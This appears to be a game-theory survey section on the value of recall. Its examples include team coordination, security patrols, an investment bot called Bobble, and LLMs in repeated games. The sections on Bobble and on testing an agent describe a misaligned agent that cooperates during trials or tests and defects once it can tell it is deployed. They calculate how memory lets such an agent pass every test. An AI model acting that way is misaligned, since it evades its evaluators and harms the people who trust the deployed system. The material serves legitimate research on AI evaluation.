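Celli and Gatti (2017), in *Computational Results for Extensive-Form Adversarial Team Games*, study the price of uncorrelation, the ratio of a team's payoff with communication or coordination to its payoff without either. In the simplest version of one of their games, an adversary secretly picks one of two actions. A spy on the team sees the choice but has no real move. Then k teammates each pick an action, and the team earns 1 if they all match the adversary and 0 otherwise. If the spy can talk, the team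 always wins. If nobody can communicate, each teammate can do no better than toss a coin, and the team wins with probability 1/2ᵏ. The tree has 2ᵏ⁺¹ end points, so the ratio, 2ᵏ, is half that number. In two-player zero-sum games, the value of recall can therefore be at least that large.

With ten teammates, the ratio is 1,024. If a fair coin replaced the adversary, the ratio would be only 2, because the teammates could agree in advance to always pick the first action and win half the games. An adversary would exploit that plan, so the teammates have to randomise, and their independent choices rarely match. If they could share one coin toss before play, they would again win half the time. Being unable to coordinate their random choices therefore accounts for a factor of 512, and not hearing the spy accounts for only a factor of 2. A single forgetful player in the team's place would mostly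 need to remember its own coin tosses.

Average losses in random games are much smaller. In Celli and Gatti's three-player games with about 2,000 end points, letting the team communicate during play as well as beforehand raised its payoff by a factor of less than 2 on average, compared with more than 45 in the worst case. *Team-maxmin equilibrium* (2016) reports that in random three-player games the average gain from coordinating random choices settles at a factor of about 1.15 as the number of actions grows. These averages are only mildly reassuring. Celli and Gatti drew every payoff at random between 0 and 1, so a team that missed the best end point usually still earned something, whereas in the worst cases a near miss earns nothing.

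The other result concerns security games, in which defenders assign patrols to targets and an attacker chooses where to strike, knowing the patrol probabilities but not the day's schedule. In *Defender (Mis)coordination in Security Games*, Jiang, Procaccia and colleagues (2013) compare agencies that plan patrols jointly with agencies that randomise independently. They call the ratio of the defenders' payoffs in the two cases the price of miscoordination. This ratio is a value of recall if we treat the defenders as a single player who assigns the patrols one by one and forgets each assignment before making the next. The solution concept here is Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the defender commits to a strategy first and the attacker responds to it.

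Suppose there are three equally valuable targets in a row. One agency can guard the left or the middle target, and the other can guard the middle or the right. If they plan together, they can leave one target open at random each day, so each target is guarded with probability 2/3. If they randomise separately, they sometimes both guard the middle, and the highest probability they can guarantee for every target is about 0.618. The ratio of these two probabilities is 1.08. With a longer row and more agencies, joint planning can keep each target guarded almost all the time, while separate planning always leaves some target guarded less than 3/4 of the time, so the ratio approaches at least 4/3.

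For identical targets, the ratio is at most e/(e − 1), or about 1.58. Each agency can keep its own part of the best joint plan but randomise independently. The agencies then sometimes cover the same target, which joint planning never requires. Jiang and colleagues prove that this overlap reduces a target's coverage by at most a fraction 1/e, about 37 percent.

With unequal targets, the ratio can grow without bound. Suppose the middle target is so attractive to the attacker that an agency must always guard it. Coordinated agencies can take turns there, so each outer target is guarded half the time. Without coordination, one agency must always stay in the middle, and the attacker can always strike the outer target that agency leaves unguarded. The ratio grows as guarding the outer targets becomes more valuable.

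Jiang and colleagues also simulated patrols in the port of Boston by two agencies with one boat each. The average ratio was at most 1.04 when the targets had similar values, but reached 1.43 when the targets between the two bases were especially attractive to the attacker. These figures assume that the agencies find the best pair of independent schedules. When the agencies instead planned one at a time, each ignoring any that had yet to plan, the average loss reached a factor of 3.35 in the worse planning order.

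## When better memory makes players worse off

A player that remembers more can do more, and in most of the games discussed so far this has helped the player. But other players may act differently once they know what that player can do. Berker and colleagues give a game in which restoring one player's memory leaves everyone worse off, including that player.

### Alice and the investment bot

Alice has a small sum of money, ε, and an investment bot called Bobble offers her a free trial. She can walk away or trust the bot. If she trusts it, Bobble acts once in the trial and, if it cooperates there, acts again with her real money. Berker and colleagues assign these payoffs:

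| Outcome | Bobble | Alice |
|---|---|---|
| Alice walks away | 0 | ε |
| Bobble defects in the trial | 0 | 2ε |
| Bobble cooperates in the trial, then takes the money | 3 | 0 |
| Bobble cooperates both times | 2 | 1 |

Alice gets 2ε if the trial fails because she keeps her money and receives a small compensation.

Suppose Bobble can't tell the trial from real use. Both of its decisions then lie in one information set, so it cooperates with the same probability p in each. If Alice trusts it, its expected payoff is

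2p² + 3p(1 − p) = 3p − p²,

which keeps rising until p = 1. Defecting pays only when the money is real, and a bot that sometimes defects will too often do so in the trial. Bobble therefore always cooperates. Trusting it gives Alice p² + 2ε(1 − p), which is more than ε for every p as long as ε is below 1, so she trusts it. The payoffs are 2 for Bobble and 1 for Alice, and the game has no other equilibrium, whether Nash, EDT or CDT.

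If Bobble regains its memory, its best plan is to cooperate in the trial and then take the money. Trusting it would leave Alice with nothing, so she walks away. With ε = 0.1, Bobble's payoff falls from 2 to 0 and Alice's falls from 1 to 0.1. The value of recall is 0/2 = 0 under all three solution concepts, and Alice's loss approaches her entire payoff as ε approaches 0.

This happens because Alice chooses before Bobble acts and knows that it remembers. If she wrongly believed that Bobble was forgetful, she would trust it, and it would collect 3 instead of 2. Memory would therefore benefit Bobble only if Alice didn't know about it.

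Forgetting keeps Bobble fully honest only if the temptation is moderate. Suppose that taking the money paid x instead of 3. Bobble's payoff under trust would be xp − (x − 2)p², and always cooperating would be best only for x up to 4, twice what honesty pays. At x = 10, Bobble would cooperate just 62.5 percent of the time. (This extension is not in the paper.)

Berker and colleagues compare their result to the Braess paradox, in which a new road can make every driver's journey longer once all drivers adjust their routes. They also cite Hirshleifer (1971), a classic work on how information can do harm when several people are involved. For example, if everyone learned in advance whose house would burn down, nobody could insure against fire.

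### One player and the decisions it never reaches

In a game with only one player, nobody else can react to the extra memory, and recall never lowers the payoff of the optimal strategy, which is also the best EDT and CDT equilibrium. But recall can lower the payoff of the worst equilibrium.

In Berker and colleagues' example, a player chooses left or right twice and forgets the first choice before making the second. The payoff is 1 for left twice, a small amount ε for right then left, and 0 whenever the second choice is right. Left is the better second choice whatever the player did first, so the only EDT or CDT equilibrium is to choose left twice.

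With recall, the second choice splits into two separate decisions, one after left and one after right. Suppose the player goes right and then left, earning ε, but would have gone right the second time if it had started with left. Changing only the first choice would lead to left and then right, which pays 0. Changing only the plan for what to do after left has no effect, because play never gets there. The plan is therefore both an EDT and a CDT equilibrium, and the value of recall under the worst equilibrium is ε. The forgetful player can't end up in an equilibrium like this, because every play of the game reaches its single information set for the second choice, where a bad action always lowers its payoff.

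Berker and colleagues regard this as a flaw in the equilibrium concepts, since a lone player can always ignore information. They remove it with two stricter concepts, EDT-Nash and CDT-Nash equilibrium. These use strategies close to the original that give every action at least a small probability, so that no information set goes unreached merely because the player avoids it. At each information set, we take the most the player could gain by changing its action there and divide it by the probability of reaching the set. An EDT-Nash equilibrium requires a sequence of such strategies that approaches the original and along which these quotients shrink to zero.

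Suppose the player in the example goes left first with a small probability δ. Switching from right to left afterwards raises the expected payoff by about δ. This gain vanishes as δ shrinks, so the ordinary definition allows the mistake. Dividing the gain by δ gives about 1 however small δ is, so the bad plan fails the test.

CDT-Nash equilibrium, from Lambert, Marple and Shoham, applies the same idea to deviations on a single visit and divides by the expected number of visits. Under perfect recall, both concepts coincide with Nash equilibrium, so a lone player must play optimally. Its value of recall is therefore at least 1 in both the worst and the best equilibrium.

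This guarantee doesn't extend to partial recall. In the earlier game, choosing right twice pays 2, choosing left twice pays 1 and a mismatch pays 0. If the player couldn't even tell its first choice from its second, both choices would lie in one information set, any change would apply to both, and the only EDT-Nash equilibrium would be to choose right twice. In the original version, the player knows which choice it is making but not what it chose before, and choosing left twice is also an EDT equilibrium. The stricter definition doesn't rule it out, since play already reaches both information sets. Berker and colleagues use this game, with left and right swapped, to show that a little extra memory can create a bad equilibrium that perfect recall would remove. If a designer adds memory in stages, an agent could therefore do worse before it does better.

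### Testing an agent that remembers

Bobble and Alice both benefit from Bobble's forgetfulness. But when a developer tests an AI agent that may be misaligned, the developer and the agent have different interests, and memory can help the agent and hurt the developer.

The loss from better memory can be calculated in a small example from the benchmark paper by Tewolde and colleagues. In deployment, a misaligned agent earns 10 for bad behaviour and 1 for good behaviour. Before deploying it, the tester runs a test with probability 4/5 and, if the agent passes, runs a second one with probability 4/5. Bad behaviour in a test ends the game with a payoff of 0. An agent that always behaves well therefore faces no tests with probability 0.2, one with probability 0.16 and two with probability 0.64. The results below follow from the paper's parameters but do not appear in it.

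An agent without memory can't tell tests from deployment or one test from another, so it behaves well with the same probability g every time. Its expected payoff is

(0.2 + 0.16g + 0.64g²)(10 − 9g),

where the first factor is the chance of reaching deployment and the second is the average payoff there. The best choice is g ≈ 0.55, for a payoff of 2.43.

An agent with perfect recall knows how many times it has acted. The first two times, it is probably in a test, so it behaves well. If it acts a third time, it must be in deployment, so it misbehaves. Its expected payoff is 0.36 × 1 + 0.64 × 10 = 6.76, so the value of recall is about 2.8. The table also includes an agent that recognises every test, which requires perfect information, not just memory.

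| Agent | Caught in a test | Deployed, behaves well | Deployed, misbehaves | Agent's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 52% | 27% | 22% | 2.43 |
| Perfect recall | 0% | 36% | 64% | 6.76 |
| Recognises every test | 0% | 0% | 100% | 10 |

Memory nearly triples the chance that the tester deploys an agent that then misbehaves, and the tests no longer catch anything.

Running more tests helps only against the forgetful agent. If there are always exactly n tests, the same kind of calculation shows that the forgetful agent's best rate of good behaviour is 10n/(9n + 9), which is 74 percent for two tests and reaches 100 percent at nine. An agent that can count would pass all n tests and then misbehave.

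Chen and colleagues study how well tests can catch a misaligned agent (screening) or make it behave well in deployment (disciplining). If the tester can commit to a testing plan, enough tests make either effect as strong as the tester likes. Screening still works if the agent sees clues that partly reveal whether a task is real. It also works if the tester can't commit, but then testing is useful only if the agent has imperfect recall.

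Good behaviour in a test can also mislead the tester when the test uses several scenarios. Tewolde and colleagues point out that an agent might never misbehave in one scenario because it hopes to be deployed and then misbehave in another.

The no-memory figures depend on the assumption that the agent can't recognise a test. Tewolde and colleagues do not measure how well this assumption holds, and the cases Kovařík and colleagues collected show that a tester can't take it for granted.

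### Language models with longer histories

In Alice and Bobble's game, memory does harm even though both players reason perfectly. Memory can also affect how well an agent reasons. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had language models play repeated games and varied how many of the most recent rounds they could see, from 0 to 80. They used seven models and four games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma and a trust game, in which players can gain in the short run by not cooperating. Two or three copies of the same model played together. After each round the game continued with a high probability, typically 99 percent, up to 500 rounds.

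Longer histories reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92.1 percent of the time with two rounds of history but only 20.6 percent with 80. Payoffs could fall too, as in the trust game, where Gemma-3-12B's average dropped from 8.59 with two rounds to 5.19 with 80. Some of the 18 declines in cooperation were only a few percentage points. In the other ten combinations, cooperation stayed above 90 percent for every history of two rounds or more.

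Cooperation could decline with a longer history because the prompt is longer or because of what the history contains. To separate the two, Liu and colleagues kept 80 rounds in the prompt for the trust game but replaced 78 of them with invented records of mutual cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models tested, but less so when more of the real history remained. Prompt length alone therefore doesn't explain the decline, which comes largely from the record of past defections. Models tend to list these defections and then use them to justify defecting themselves. Cooperation generally declined less when models didn't write out their reasoning before each decision. With 80 rounds visible in the trust game, Llama-3.3-70B always cooperated when it answered directly, but only 6.9 percent of the time when it reasoned first.

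Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned one model, Mistral-7B, on reasoning that focused on long-term consequences. All the training examples came from a public goods game, in which players decide whether to contribute to a common pot. With 80 rounds visible, fine-tuning raised cooperation in that game from 50 to almost 100 percent. Cooperation also rose in the three other games, for instance from 35 to 100 percent in the trust game. This suggests that thinking ahead protects cooperation. However, although Liu and colleagues selected the examples for their reasoning and not for the action chosen, 98 percent ended in a decision to cooperate, so the model may partly have learned simply to cooperate. It can't merely have learned to repeat a label, because the actions have different labels in the other games.

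These results resemble the story of Alice and Bobble, but they don't test it. The main experiments change every player's memory at once, whereas the value of recall measures the effect of changing only one player's. Liu and colleagues also paired players that saw 80 rounds with players that saw two. These mixed pairs cooperated less than pairs in which both players saw two rounds. This was mainly because the long-memory players defected more, not because their partners anticipated this and refused to trust them.

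The repeated game also lacks the theoretical reason for harm found in Alice and Bobble's game, where recall removes the cooperative equilibrium. Players who can sustain cooperation in a repeated game by looking at the last two rounds can still do so when they see 80, by ignoring the other 78. The models fail to do this because of how they reason, which training can change.

Having no memory at all usually reduced cooperation. In the trust game, no model cooperated more than 15 percent of the time without any history. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Gemma-3-12B cooperated 2.7 percent of the time with no history and 100 percent of the time with one round of history. Players need some memory to reward cooperation and punish defection, whereas Bobble cooperates because it has no memory.

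### Making others believe in the forgetting

Bobble gains from forgetting only if Alice believes that it forgets. The same is true in many of the examples in which Schlegel and Sun let a player openly choose to forget. In one, a shopkeeper faces the same customer on two days. The customer wants one item each day and values it equally on both days, at an amount equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A shopkeeper who remembers will raise the price on the second day if the customer buys on the first. The customer foresees this and is less willing to buy on the first day, so the shopkeeper has to start at 0.3 and earns 0.45 on average. A shopkeeper who forgets the customer charges 0.5 each day and earns 0.5 on average.

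The shopkeeper's value of recall is thus 0.9, which means that remembering hurts the shopkeeper. But the customer, unlike Alice, benefits from the other side's memory. On the same assumptions, the customer's average gain over the two days is 0.325 if the shopkeeper remembers and 0.25 if not (this calculation is not in the paper).

Sometimes forgetting helps only if a whole group does it. Schlegel and Sun imagine a gang that extorts one business after another and kills owners who offer too little, so that later owners will fear it. One owner who forgets the earlier murders gains nothing, because the gang still wants to frighten the rest. If all the owners forget and the gang sees them do it, violence no longer builds a reputation, and the owners can offer less.

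A promise to forget is hard to believe when a player would gain by breaking it. Bobble would earn 3 by secretly keeping its memory while Alice trusted it, but only 2 by forgetting. With the secure hardware that Schlegel and Sun propose, Alice could check that Bobble's program deletes its record of the trial. The program would run in an isolated part of a processor that even the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read or alter. However, researchers have extracted secrets from such hardware, for example by observing patterns of memory access.

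Even with perfect deletion, Alice also needs Bobble to be unable to tell from its current inputs that the trial is over. A date or an account balance might be enough for Bobble to tell.
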